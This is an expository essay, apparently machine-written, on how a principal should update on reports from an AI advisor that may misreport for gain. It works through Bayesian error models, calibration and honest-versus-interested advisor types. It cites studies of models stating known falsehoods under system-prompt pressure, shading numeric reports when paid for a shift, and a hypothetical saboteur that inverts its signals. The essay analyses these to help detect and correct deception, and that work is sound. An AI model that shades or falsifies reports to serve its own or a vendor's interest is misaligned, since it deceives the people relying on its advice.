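# Supra-Bayesian updating on advice from an AI that may report strategically

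## What the principal must work out from a report

Supra-Bayesian updating is a method for deciding what to believe after hearing someone else's opinion. The decision-maker treats the stated opinion as data, roughly as she would an instrument reading, and combines it with her earlier belief using Bayes' rule. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) contrasts this with the simpler procedure of taking a weighted average of the experts' opinions. Statisticians and decision analysts developed the method with human experts in mind, such as engineers and weather forecasters.

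Unlike a thermometer, an advisor often has a stake in what people do with its report. AI systems now rank search results, assess product listings and draft negotiating messages. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Truthful AI Advisors* that the system's objective in such work may be a purchase or more engagement, while the user's interest is different. Such an advisor may choose its words for their effect on the principal, who then has to work out how much of the report to believe.

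The principal is the person or institution that receives the advice and makes the decision, and the advisor is the AI that gives the advice. The advisor privately observes something about the world, called its signal, and then sends a report that may or may not match the signal. Saying that an AI "wants" an outcome means that its training or instructions favour reports that lead to that outcome over another. The calculations are the same whether or not the AI has desires in any fuller sense.

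### A report from an honest advisor

Suppose a principal must decide whether her company should install a software update, and an AI has examined the code. The update is either safe or unsafe, and her prior probability for each is 1/2. The examination gives the AI a signal, "safe" or "unsafe", which is correct with probability 0.9 whether the update is safe or not. The AI reports "safe".

To use this, the principal needs the likelihood of the report, meaning its probability in each state of the world. If the AI simply passes on its signal, the likelihood of "safe" is 0.9 when the update is safe and 0.1 when it is not. Bayes' rule then takes her from the prior to the posterior, her belief after the evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite:

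posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The principal's prior odds that an update is safe are 1, and the likelihood ratio for a "safe" report is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so her posterior odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 updates, 500 are safe, and the AI reports 450 of them as safe. It also reports 50 of the 500 unsafe updates as safe, so 450 of its 500 "safe" reports are true.

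The posterior equals the AI's accuracy here only because the prior was even. If the principal had started with a probability of 1/5, or odds of 1/4, the same report would have raised her odds to 9/4, a probability of about 0.69. In both cases, the report affects her belief only through the likelihood ratio. If the AI would be just as likely to say "safe" about an unsafe update as about a safe one, the ratio is 1 and her belief should not change, however confident the wording.

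### Competence and reporting strategy

The figures 0.9 and 0.1 rest on two assumptions at once: that the examination is right 90% of the time, and that the AI reports what it found. Write θ for the state of the world, s for the signal and m for the report. Then

P(m | θ) = Σₛ P(s | θ) × P(m | s)

To find P(m | θ), the probability of report m in state θ, the principal considers every signal s the advisor might have received. For each signal, she multiplies P(s | θ), the probability of that signal in that state, by P(m | s), the probability that the advisor sends m after seeing s, and then she adds up the products. P(s | θ) represents the advisor's competence, P(m | s) is its reporting strategy, and P(m | θ) is her error model of the advisor. This calculation assumes that the report depends on the state only through the signal, which is safe enough if s covers everything the advisor has observed.

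Now let the AI's vendor earn more when customers install updates, and suppose that the AI passes on every good signal but turns half of its bad ones into "safe". An unsafe update now gets a "safe" report with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and a safe one with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. With the same 90% examination and the same even prior, three reporting strategies leave a principal who knows the strategy in quite different places:

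| Reporting strategy | P("safe" given safe) | P("safe" given unsafe) | Belief that the update is safe, after "safe" | The same belief, after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports every signal honestly | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Hides half of the bad signals | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Always says "safe" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | never sent |

A report of "unsafe" is equally strong evidence whether the AI hides half of the bad signals or none of them, because an AI that leans towards "safe" says "unsafe" only after it has seen a bad signal.

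An honest advisor with a poor test, one that passes 95% of safe updates and 55% of unsafe ones, would have exactly the same error model as the advisor that hides half of its bad signals. The principal could not tell them apart from reports and outcomes, and for a single report she would not need to, since her posterior is 0.63 either way. Competence and reporting strategy should still be kept separate, because the strategy may change when the principal raises the stakes or announces how she will use the answer, while the test's error rate does not. She may therefore learn a lot about the advisor's competence from a good record in a period when its answers had no consequences, but rather little about what it will say when they do.

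In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure language models' accuracy and honesty separately. They asked a model about a fact three times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. They also put the same fact into a prompt that gave the model a reason to say something false. They measured accuracy by comparing the model's belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing its statement in the second kind of prompt with its belief. Across 27 models, all now well out of date, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60).

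A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, shows the same split. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) ranks it ahead of every other Claude model except Claude Mythos 5 on a test of factual knowledge that adds points for correct answers and deducts them for wrong ones. On MASK, though, it was less honest than the other Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. When a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) steered it towards claims such as that the moon landing was faked, the model noted in its written reasoning that the claim was false and made it anyway, partly because it judged the request "low-harm". Its report therefore contradicted a correct signal. Yet in automated audits the same model falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than its predecessors did. A single honesty score for a model therefore looks like a poor substitute for P(m | s), which can change with the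 situation.

MASK's measurement is also limited because it takes a model's belief from another report, the one the model gives when the testers see no reason for it to lie. Nobody observes the signal directly, so if an advisor had some reason to misreport even in answer to a neutral question, the test would classify it as ignorant rather than dishonest.

### Two literatures, each with half of the formula

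Decision analysts were the first to study the problem, and they focused on the expert's competence. *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris 1974) presented the first fully Bayesian theory of how to use an expert, and *Combining Expert Judgments* (Morris 1977) derived from it a rule for experts whose stated probabilities match the frequency of events. Dennis Lindley and Christian Genest, among others, continued the work, and *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek 1986) included an annotated bibliography of the field. These writers mostly assumed that the expert says what he thinks. Under that assumption, P(m | s) is 1 when the report matches the signal and 0 otherwise, and the only difficulty is judging how good the expert is.

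Game theorists studied the reporting strategy. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender who chooses how much to reveal to a receiver whose action affects them both. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the sender designs an investigation in advance but cannot distort its result. Both models allow the sender any degree of self-interest but assume competence, meaning that sender and receiver agree on how signals arise from states.

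*Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008) surveys work on expert advice in game theory and decision analysis and finds the two sets of results "very poorly connected". This is because the two fields start from different premises. A game theorist has to work out what a self-interested expert would say and what a listener who understands his motives would conclude, which requires both parties to share a map from states to observations. In decision analysis the listener has no such map. She consults the expert because she does not understand his field, and she cannot break his opinion down into the evidence behind it. Instead, she asks herself, for each state, what she would expect the expert to say if an honest clairvoyant had told her that state would occur. Her answer is the likelihood she uses. It is a subjective judgment about the expert, and it gives her no obvious way to calculate how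 he would shade his opinion if he had something to gain.

So each side made its problem tractable by assuming away what the other side studied. One exception is a 1989 paper by Bayarri and DeGroot, which Valsecchi discusses, where experts misstate their probabilities to keep their influence over later decisions. Still, the survey ends by calling for work that would couple "subjective learning behavior of non-experts with strategic behavior of experts".

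An AI advisor falls in the gap between decision analysis and game theory. The principal seldom knows what information the system used or how it reached its answer, which is the problem decision analysts study. She also faces the game theorist's problem, because the developer may have trained the system to pursue goals other than hers.

### A principal who models only competence

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, work out what happens when the principal stops at competence and the advisor does not. Their decision maker is estimating a number. She believes that the advisor's recommendation S is the true value plus random noise, so she averages it with her prior estimate μ, giving it a weight of r for each unit of weight on her prior:

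estimate = (μ + r × S) / (1 + r)

The advisor knows this and wants her estimate to land on some target T. It therefore recommends

S = T + (T − μ) / r

and if one puts this into her averaging rule, the estimate comes out at exactly T.

Suppose the principal expects 20 faults in an update, the advisor wants her to believe there are 16, and she gives its advice the same weight as her own view. The advisor reports 12, and the average is 16. If she grows wary and gives the advice half the weight of her own view, the advisor reports 8 and she still ends up at 16. A flat discount is the natural way to be sceptical, but it doesn't change her final estimate if the advisor knows the discount and can report any number. (The true number may also be 16, in which case the advisor's exaggeration corrects her mistaken prior and leaves her better off.) In the full model, she can also consult an AI of her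 own. If that AI's answer differs from the advisor's target, the advisor misses the target, but only when it can't tell whether she will consult her AI. If she always does, the advisor allows for that in its report.

People seem to average in roughly this way. In an online forecasting game with 69 participants, Liu and Sinchaisri gave people recommendations from two AI sources. The rule that best fitted the participants' final forecasts put about a third of the weight on their own first guess and the rest on the two recommendations.

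### Incentive, best response and equilibrium

In the software example, the AI can say only "safe" or "unsafe", so it cannot raise a trusting principal's probability that an update is safe above 0.9, but it may not need to. Suppose she installs an update whenever she is at least 80% sure it is safe, and the AI gains from every installation, safe or not. An advisor's incentive is how much its choice of report changes the outcome it wants. If the principal treats every report as honest, she installs the update after "safe" and not after "unsafe", so the AI always has an incentive to say "safe". Saying "safe" every time is then its best response, the strategy that serves it best given how she reads reports. Over 1,000 updates, she installs all 1,000, believing each is 90% likely to be safe, but 500 are unsafe.

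A principal who understood this would change how she reads the reports. If the AI always says "safe", that report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so her belief stays at 1/2 and she installs nothing. Once she ignores the reports, the AI has nothing to gain by changing what it says. The two are then in equilibrium, because each one's rule is a best response to the other's. The examination behind the reports is 90% accurate, but she learns nothing from it. When the conflict of interest is milder, some information gets through, and Crawford and Sobel showed a sense in which more does as the two parties' preferences come closer.

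If the principal assumes that the advisor plays an equilibrium strategy, it can infer that strategy from the advisor's motives without having watched it report. But AI advisors may not behave that way. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the sender's part in Crawford and Sobel's game. The model sees a number between 0 and 1, and its payoff is highest if the listener acts on a number slightly higher by a set amount, called the bias. In equilibrium the sender should name only a range. The models mostly announced the true number plus their bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum.

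If the model exaggerates by the amount of its bias, a principal who takes the report at face value is misled by that amount. A principal who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, so the exaggeration gains the model nothing. This can't be an equilibrium, because once the principal subtracts the bias, the model would do better to exaggerate more. Models can also use the vaguer strategy of reporting only a range. When the prompt told them how many ranges the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages. I think this is a problem for both of the principal's shortcuts, taking the report at face value and subtracting the bias.

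Equilibrium theory would have led the principal to expect a vague report, but she would have received a shifted number. She would have expected the shifted number if she had relied on the models' record, though a change of prompt could have led to a range instead.

The principal must then work out how to model the advisor's errors when she is unsure of its competence and motives, and whether she, or whoever builds the advisor, can make honesty its best response. If so, she doesn't have to guess its reporting strategy, and a report of "safe" again supports a probability of 0.9.

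## Updating on an honest but fallible advisor

Suppose for now that the AI always reports what it believes. The principal still has to decide how far to trust it, and this gets harder when the AI states a probability instead of a verdict. If it says that an update is safe with probability 0.95, she could adopt 0.95 as her own belief, choose a value between 0.95 and her prior, or become more confident than the AI. Which of these is right depends on how she models the AI's errors.

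### An opinion as the result of an experiment

Morris compared consulting an expert to performing an experiment. When the expert states a probability, the experiment has very many possible results, and finding the likelihood of each one is a lot of work. In *Combining Expert Judgments*, Morris proved that the principal can skip most of this work if the expert is calibrated and the unknown is a continuous quantity. She multiplies his probability distribution by her own prior and normalises the product, rescaling it so that the total probability is 1.

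Suppose the principal's prior for the number of faults in an update is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and the AI's distribution is centred on 12 with a standard deviation of 2. Multiplying the two gives a normal distribution centred on 13.6 with a standard deviation of about 1.8, which is closer to the AI's figure because the AI is more certain. The weight r in Liu and Sinchaisri's averaging rule can be derived in the same way, as the variance of the prior divided by the variance of the advisor's distribution, which here is 16/4 = 4.

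The same multiplication works for two states. If the principal's prior for "safe" is 1/5 and the AI reports 0.95, the products are 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 for safe and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for unsafe. Her posterior for "safe" is then 0.19/0.23, or about 0.83.

The rule treats the AI's stated probabilities as the likelihood, which is a strong assumption. It holds only if a report of "19 to 1" is 19 times as probable for a safe update as for an unsafe one. So the AI has to be honest and calibrated, and its figure must not already include the information behind the principal's prior.

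"Calibrated" has two meanings in this literature. In the everyday sense, a forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as his probabilities imply. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) gives the example of a meteorologist who forecasts a 2/3 chance of rain on many days, only half of which turn out rainy. His forecasts are still useful if the listener treats his 2/3 as 1/2. Lindley later introduced a second sense, in which an expert is calibrated for a particular principal if that principal would adopt his probability as her own.

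Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, showed that the principal should adopt the expert's probability unchanged if the two once had the same information and the same probabilities, and only the expert has learned anything since. With a prior of 1/5 and a report of 0.95, she would then believe 0.95, whereas Morris's rule gives 0.83.

The two answers differ because they assume different things about what went into the AI's figure. If the AI knew that only one update in five is safe, its 0.95 already allows for that, and a principal who multiplies by her prior counts the same fact twice. If the AI started from even odds and looked only at the code, she is right to multiply. One formula covers both cases, as long as the evidence that each party holds separately is independent once the true state is given:

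posterior odds = principal's odds × advisor's odds / odds on the shared evidence alone

When the principal and the AI share the base rate, the odds are 1/4 × 19 / (1/4) = 19, a probability of 0.95. When they share nothing, the last term is 1 and the result is the same as Morris's. A principal who asks an AI for a probability should therefore also ask what base rate it started from.

### The log-odds model

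Few advisors are calibrated enough for either rule. Lindley, Tversky and Brown built a model for an advisor who may be overconfident, underconfident or biased toward one side. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 1/2 has log-odds of 0, 0.95 has about 2.9, and 0.05 has about −2.9. Log-odds can take any value, as a normal distribution requires. A constant error size is also more plausible for log-odds than for probabilities, since people state probabilities near 0 or 1 more precisely than those near 1/2.

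Write q for the log-odds that the AI reports. Over many safe updates, the principal expects q to follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and variance σ². Over many unsafe ones, she expects the mean to be μ₀ and the variance to be the same. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio then depends on how far q lies from each mean:

log likelihood ratio = [(q − μ₀)² − (q − μ₁)²] / 2σ² = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ² × (q − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2)

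She adds this to her prior log-odds. The formula subtracts the midpoint of the two means, which removes any general bias in the reports, and then scales the result. The multiplier is large if the AI's reports on safe and unsafe updates are far apart compared with their scatter.

Let the means be +1 and −1, so that the AI does equally well on both kinds of update and the midpoint is 0. Starting from an even prior, the principal reaches these beliefs:

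| Variance of the reports | Multiplier | Her belief after a report of 0.70 | Her belief after a report of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

With a variance of 2, she adopts the reported probability as her own. With a variance of 4, she halves the report's log-odds, so a report of 0.95 gives her a probability of 0.81. If she had a different prior, she would add her prior log-odds to the report's adjusted log-odds, which is Morris's rule when the variance is 2.

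The first row comes from an example in the 1978 report. It is the surprising one because the principal ends up more confident than her advisor. She knows that the AI seldom gives a high figure to an unsafe update, and the AI has not allowed for this. Lindley and colleagues give an extreme example, a forecaster who says 0.6 before every rainy day and 0.4 before every dry one. Anyone who knows this habit can be certain of rain on hearing 0.6.

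If an advisor is lopsided, the principal must also correct for the midpoint between its average reports. Suppose the AI's reported log-odds average +2 for safe updates and 0 for unsafe ones, again with a variance of 2. The midpoint is 1, so the principal must subtract 1 from the log-odds the AI reports. A reported probability of 0.95 then takes her from an even prior to 0.87, and a seemingly neutral report of 0.5 takes her down to 0.27. An advisor can be lopsided without any motive to mislead. Lindley and colleagues give the example of appendicitis, which they say is easier to recognise when it is present than to rule out when the pain has another cause.

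They also split the variance in two. In their example, 1 of the 1.25 is variation in what the advisor believes, and 0.25 is error in turning that belief into a number. The second part is hard to reduce with people, because someone asked twice remembers the first answer. A language model can answer the same question many times in fresh conversations. If the errors are independent, averaging the answers removes most of the 0.25, and the multiplier rises from 1.6 towards 2. Averaging does not reduce errors in the belief itself.

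### When a weighted average is a Bayesian update

Many people would rather average than do any of this. If the principal's prior is r and the AI reports a probability p, a linear average with weight w gives

posterior = w × p + (1 − w) × r

Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, showed that a linear updating formula can be an application of Bayes' rule. They considered a principal who can't specify the full distribution of reports she might hear, only its mean. She wants an updating formula that is consistent with some joint distribution of reports and events, whatever the rest of the distribution of reports looks like. They proved that the formula has to be linear.

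This is because the laws of probability require the average of the posteriors she might reach to equal her prior. Otherwise she could predict, before hearing the report, which way the advice would shift her belief on average, and she should already have made that shift. If the formula is linear, the average posterior depends only on the average report. If it is curved, the average posterior also depends on how spread out the reports are, which she has not specified.

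So she needs her prior r, the report m that she expects on average, and a weight w. In *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, Romeijn (2020) finds that, with one advisor, the simple average above is Bayesian only if m equals r. If they differ, she can respond to the actual report p by using r + w × (p − m) instead, as long as the result stays between 0 and 1.

Romeijn also shows that, under certain assumptions, the weight equals the advisor's "truth-conduciveness", the probability that it endorses a true claim minus the probability that it endorses a false one. For the AI that called 90% of safe updates and 10% of unsafe ones "safe", this is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If "safe" counts as a report of 1, a prior of 1/2 gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as Bayes' rule. But with a prior of 1/5, the same weight gives 0.84 instead of the correct 0.69. The AI would now say "safe"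 26% of the time, more often than the prior of 20%, so the condition on the expected report fails. A weight that suits an advisor on one set of questions may therefore be wrong on another, even if the advisor has not changed.

Averaging also always gives a result between the two opinions. If the principal and the AI each start at even odds and reach a probability of 0.8 on separate evidence, their combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94, but any average of their opinions is still 0.8.

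### Estimating the error model from past answers

A principal with a file of old reports and known outcomes doesn't have to guess the means and the variance. She can fit the line directly:

corrected log-odds = a × reported log-odds + b

Machine-learning researchers call this Platt scaling, and it is the Lindley model in another form. The slope a corresponds to (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ², and b combines the correction for lean with the log-odds of the base rate in the old questions, so the fit assumes that base rate. If half of the old updates were safe and only a fifth of the new ones are likely to be, the principal should subtract the old base rate's log-odds and add her own prior log-odds.

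*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted such a line to the stated probabilities of seven language models, separately for each model and subject area. It estimated a and b on half of the cases and applied them to the other half, so that no case's outcome influenced its own correction. It measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. The score fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four untrained models and by no more than 0.007 for the three trained ones. The models' ability to rank true cases above false ones hardly changed, as expected, because a line with a positive slope keeps the reports in the same order. Most of the untrained models' excess error came from how they used the probability scale, and correcting it took only two numbers per subject area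 for each model.

An advisor's error can remain large after recalibration. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports results for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on forecasting questions. Combining three of its forecasts improved the Brier score only from 0.146 to 0.143, which suggests that little of the error was noise in stating the number. Platt scaling brought the score down to 0.129, still well above the human baseline of 0.061. Recalibrating an advisor's forecasts can't give the principal information that the advisor never had.

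A good calibration score does not show that an advisor's stated confidence is informative. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), the researchers asked a model how likely it was to answer questions correctly without looking anything up, then fitted a flexible rising curve to its replies. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can bring this gap to zero by stating its overall accuracy every time, which would not help the user tell right answers from wrong ones.

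On some tasks, some models' stated confidence says little about whether their answers are right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Confidence differed a lot between models, so it mostly indicated which model had produced the answer. The fitted slope for such an advisor would be near zero, and the principal should keep her prior.

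A single correction line may also be too crude. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest. Applying the same correction to all tasks would make the answers to easy questions even more underconfident. Human experts show a similar pattern. Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi (2020), in *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models*, used judgments from six fisheries experts who had estimated the size of fish stocks relative to their unfished size. Compared with the known true values, the experts' estimates were too high for depleted stocks and too low for healthy ones.

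Perälä and colleagues let each expert's bias vary smoothly with the true value and gave each expert a reliability parameter, which widens the stated uncertainty of an overconfident expert. Their hierarchical model estimates the experts together. Experts with similar training share a pattern of bias, though each may differ from it, so the model can use the others' records to supplement a short record for one expert. Correcting the experts' judgments this way gave better estimates than using the raw judgments or assuming nothing.

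The same idea suits AI advisors, whose users often have plenty of data on some kinds of question and little on others. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a forecasting system has one slope and one intercept for all questions, plus a small offset for each of nine sources. The fitting procedure pulls each offset towards zero unless the data support it. The system was overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. Some of the historical tests may overstate the method's performance, because forecasts of the same question made on different dates could appear in both the fitting and test data.

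### Objections to the method

The most common complaint is that nobody can say what the likelihood is. Lindley and colleagues conceded that nobody had yet shown whether laymen or experts could supply the necessary judgments for any serious problem. Perälä and colleagues think this difficulty is probably why averaging became more popular. Morris himself later tried to avoid it by deriving a multiplication rule from axioms, without an explicit likelihood. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (Clemen, 1986) replied that the principal still has to calibrate the expert, and that doing this properly brings back the task Morris wanted to avoid. *Another Look at an Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution* (Lindley, 1986) rejected one of the axioms because it led to conflicting answers for discrete and continuous quantities.

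The better reply is that the principal can reuse the same error model. Lindley and colleagues admitted that their method looks needlessly complicated for a single question, but argued that it is worthwhile over a whole set. That advantage was modest with a human expert, who might give a few dozen opinions. An AI can answer thousands of test questions in a day, so the principal can measure its error model, at least for questions whose answers she can check.

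Double counting is harder to deal with. Suppose the principal and the AI each start from even odds that an update is safe, and each arrive at a probability of 0.8. If they relied on separate evidence, she should move to 0.94. If they read the same test results, she should stay at 0.8. Clemen's main criticism of the multiplication rule was that it gives her no way to express this dependence. The formula with shared evidence does, but she has to know what the AI has read, which she often won't with a language model. Simon French raised a related worry with Lindley and his colleagues: if the two parties have tended to agree in the past, the likelihood of a report may depend on the principal's own prior. They answered that data known to both parties might account for the agreement.

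She can also roughly estimate how much the AI's information overlaps with her own by recording her probability before each report and later regressing the outcomes on both her probabilities and the AI's. If the AI only repeats what she already knows, its coefficient will be near zero, however accurate its reports are. This estimates only the average overlap, and the overlap on any one question could be much larger or smaller.

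The update is also sensitive to the assumptions. In the table above, a report of 0.95 leads to 0.99 if the variance is 1.25 and 0.81 if it is 4, and a principal who relies on intuition could easily confuse the two variances. Borrowing a multiplier from elsewhere can make forecasts worse. Earlier work had found that language models hedge towards 0.5 and had multiplied their log-odds by √3, about 1.7, to compensate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that applying the same multiplier to a new set of forecasts without refitting made the Brier score 1.7% worse. It also caused a 61% increase in a measure of how far the probabilities of a claim and its negation were from adding up to 1.

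Refitting the model on the advisor's own record doesn't settle the shape of the distribution. Under the normal model, a more extreme report is always stronger evidence. *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* (Lindley, 1983) recommended t-distributions for opinions about uncertain quantities, and these allow for occasional large errors. Suppose the log-odds example uses t-distributions with means of +1 and −1, a variance of 2 and four degrees of freedom, which makes large errors fairly common. From an even prior, a report of 0.95 now takes the principal to 0.91, but a report of 0.9975 takes her only to 0.82, because a figure so far from the AI's usual range is more likely to be a mistake. She may not be able to tell from past data which model is right, since extreme reports are rare. If her decision depends on an extreme report, she should calculate the result under both models.

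These corrections all assume that the advisor will err on the next question as it did on earlier ones. That is reasonable for a fisheries scientist who tends to overrate depleted stocks, or for a model that is overconfident on hard questions. But μ₁, μ₀ and σ² don't account for what the advisor stands to gain from the answer. Suppose the principal estimated means of +1 and −1 and a variance of 2 from tests in which nothing depended on the reports, and the AI now gains whenever she installs an update. If this raises its average report on unsafe updates from −1 to 0 and changes nothing else, a report of 0.95 supports a belief of only 0.77, but her fitted model still gives 0.95.

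## Adding the advisor's motives to the error model

If the AI may gain from a particular answer, the principal has to allow for that in the likelihood. She seldom knows whether the AI will act on its interest, so her error model has to cover both cases.

### Mixing an honest type with an interested one

In game theory, a type is one of the possible versions of a player whose aims the other players can't see. Suppose the principal thinks the AI is one of two types. The honest type reports its signal, and the interested type follows some other fixed rule that she can write down. Her probability that the AI is honest is the alignment probability, α. The likelihood of a report m in state θ is then a weighted average:

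P(m | θ) = α × P(m | θ, honest) + (1 − α) × P(m | θ, interested)

This assumes that the AI's type does not depend on the state. The assumption would fail if, say, vendors tended to supply a biased advisor along with a bad update.

Suppose the examination is again 90% accurate, the prior is even, and α is 0.8. If the interested type always says "safe", a safe update gets a "safe" report with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92, and an unsafe update gets one with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. The principal's belief that the update is safe after a "safe" report is therefore 0.92/(0.92 + 0.28), or about 0.77, instead of the 0.9 it would be if she were certain the AI was honest. If she installs updates only when she is at least 80% sure they are safe, she no longer installs this one.

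A report of "safe" also changes the probability that the AI is honest. An honest AI says "safe" only half the time and the interested type always does, so hearing "safe" lowers that probability from 0.8 to 2/3. Given the report, the update is safe with probability 0.9 if the AI is honest and 0.5 if it is the interested type, whose report carries no information. Weighting these by 2/3 and 1/3 gives 0.77 again. If she kept the original weights, she would get 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 and wrongly install the update.

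After "unsafe", her belief that the update is safe still falls to 0.1, as it did when the AI hid half of its bad signals. Here only the honest type sends that report, so the 0.8 probability of that type multiplies both likelihoods and cancels. A report against interest, one that the interested type would never send, therefore changes her belief as much as it would if she were certain the AI was honest, for any α above zero.

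She does have to know which report the advisor's interest favors. If she splits the 0.2 evenly between a type that always says "safe" and a type that always says "unsafe", neither report is against interest. Her probability of "safe" is then 0.82 after a "safe" report and 0.18 after an "unsafe" one.

An AI that wanted to harm the company might instead report the opposite of its signal. With α still at 0.8, the probability of hearing "safe" is now 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for a safe update and 0.26 for an unsafe one, so that report raises her probability that the update is safe to 0.74. Hearing "unsafe" lowers it only to 0.26, because a saboteur also calls safe updates unsafe.

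| α | Other type always says "safe": belief after "safe", even prior | The same, prior of 1/5 | Other type inverts its signal: belief after "safe", even prior | The same, after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

An advisor type that always says "safe" makes a "safe" report weaker evidence but can't reverse its meaning. If the dishonest type instead inverts its reports, the principal learns nothing from a report when α, the probability that the advisor is honest, is 0.5. When α is below 0.5, she should treat a report as evidence for the opposite of what it says.

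A low prior probability of safety also makes a "safe" report more suspicious. If only one update in five is safe, an honest AI says "safe" about 26% of the time. Hearing "safe" then lowers the probability that the AI is honest from 0.8 to 0.51, compared with 0.67 under an even prior.

The 0.63 in the table also appeared earlier, for an AI known to hide half of its bad signals. From a single report, the principal can't distinguish that AI from one that is equally likely to be honest or to always say "safe". With more reports she can, because one "unsafe" rules out the type that always says "safe".

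### Noise, constant bias and intent

Suppose the AI calls an update safe and the update then fails. That one failure is consistent with three explanations. The AI may have missed the fault when it examined the update, which is noise. It may lean towards "safe" regardless of who gains, which is a constant bias. Or it may have found the fault and left it out of its report because its vendor profits from installations. This last case is intent, in the limited sense that the report depends on what the advisor gains.

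Collecting more reports may not reveal whether an advisor is lying. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) describes a game in which a scorekeeper reports which of two buttons pays out. Partway through, the reports flip. Either the payouts have swapped or the scorekeeper has begun to report the opposite of every result, and all later reports fit both explanations equally well. Independently checking one result shows which explanation is right, but only because a scorekeeper in this game never stops lying once it starts.

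Checked answers are weaker evidence about the software advisor, and their value depends on the question. Suppose the principal asks the AI about an update she knows is unsafe. If it says "unsafe", it can't be the type that always says "safe". If it says "safe", α drops from 0.8 to 0.08/0.28, about 0.29. If she knew the update was safe, a "safe" report would only lower α to 0.78. The best test questions are therefore ones that an interested advisor would not want to answer truthfully.

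But a constant bias may also cause an AI to fail such a test, so to detect intent, the principal has to change what the advisor gains and see whether its errors change too. *Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, 2026) did this with four small open models that accept images. Each model saw a red circle above a numbered axis and reported its position to a client who would move there. In one condition, the prompt offered a simulated payment for accuracy. In another, the payment was highest if the client ended up three units to one side of the circle, and the side varied between scenes. Two controls tested competence: a neutral question about the circle's position, and a plain instruction to report a number three units off.

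One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, passed both controls on all 120 pictures and reported the true position every time when accuracy was rewarded. When the shift was rewarded, it reported exactly the shifted number for 87 pictures. Neither misreading nor a constant bias can explain those 87 reports. For most of the other 33 pictures, it either reported the true position or overshot the shifted number. When the prompt gave the position in words, the model shifted all 120 reports. The average shift was about the same with pictures as with words, so a principal who tracked only the average would have missed the difference.

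Another model, Gemma 3 4B, read the pictures poorly. It answered the neutral question correctly for only 75 pictures and gave the true position for only 48 when it was paid for accuracy. Its errors under the other payment are therefore a mix of misreading and shading.

The principal can run an easier check by counting how often the AI reports against its own interest. If half of all updates are unsafe, an honest AI should say "unsafe" about half the time. Too few such reports could mean either a constant bias or an intent to mislead, while a count close to the expected number is evidence against a strong lean of either kind.

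### Known and uncertain bias

With a numerical report, the principal can sometimes remove the effect of a motive completely. Let

report = signal + bias

where the signal is the true number plus noise. If the true number, the noise and the bias are normally distributed and independent, her best estimate is

estimate = prior mean + w × (report − average bias − prior mean)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance + bias variance)

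Suppose again that she expects 20 faults, with a variance of 16, and that the AI's noise has a variance of 4. If she knows that the AI always understates the number by exactly 4, the bias variance is 0 and w is 0.8. If the AI reports 8, she infers that the signal was 12 and estimates 13.6 faults, the same as if an honest AI had reported 12.

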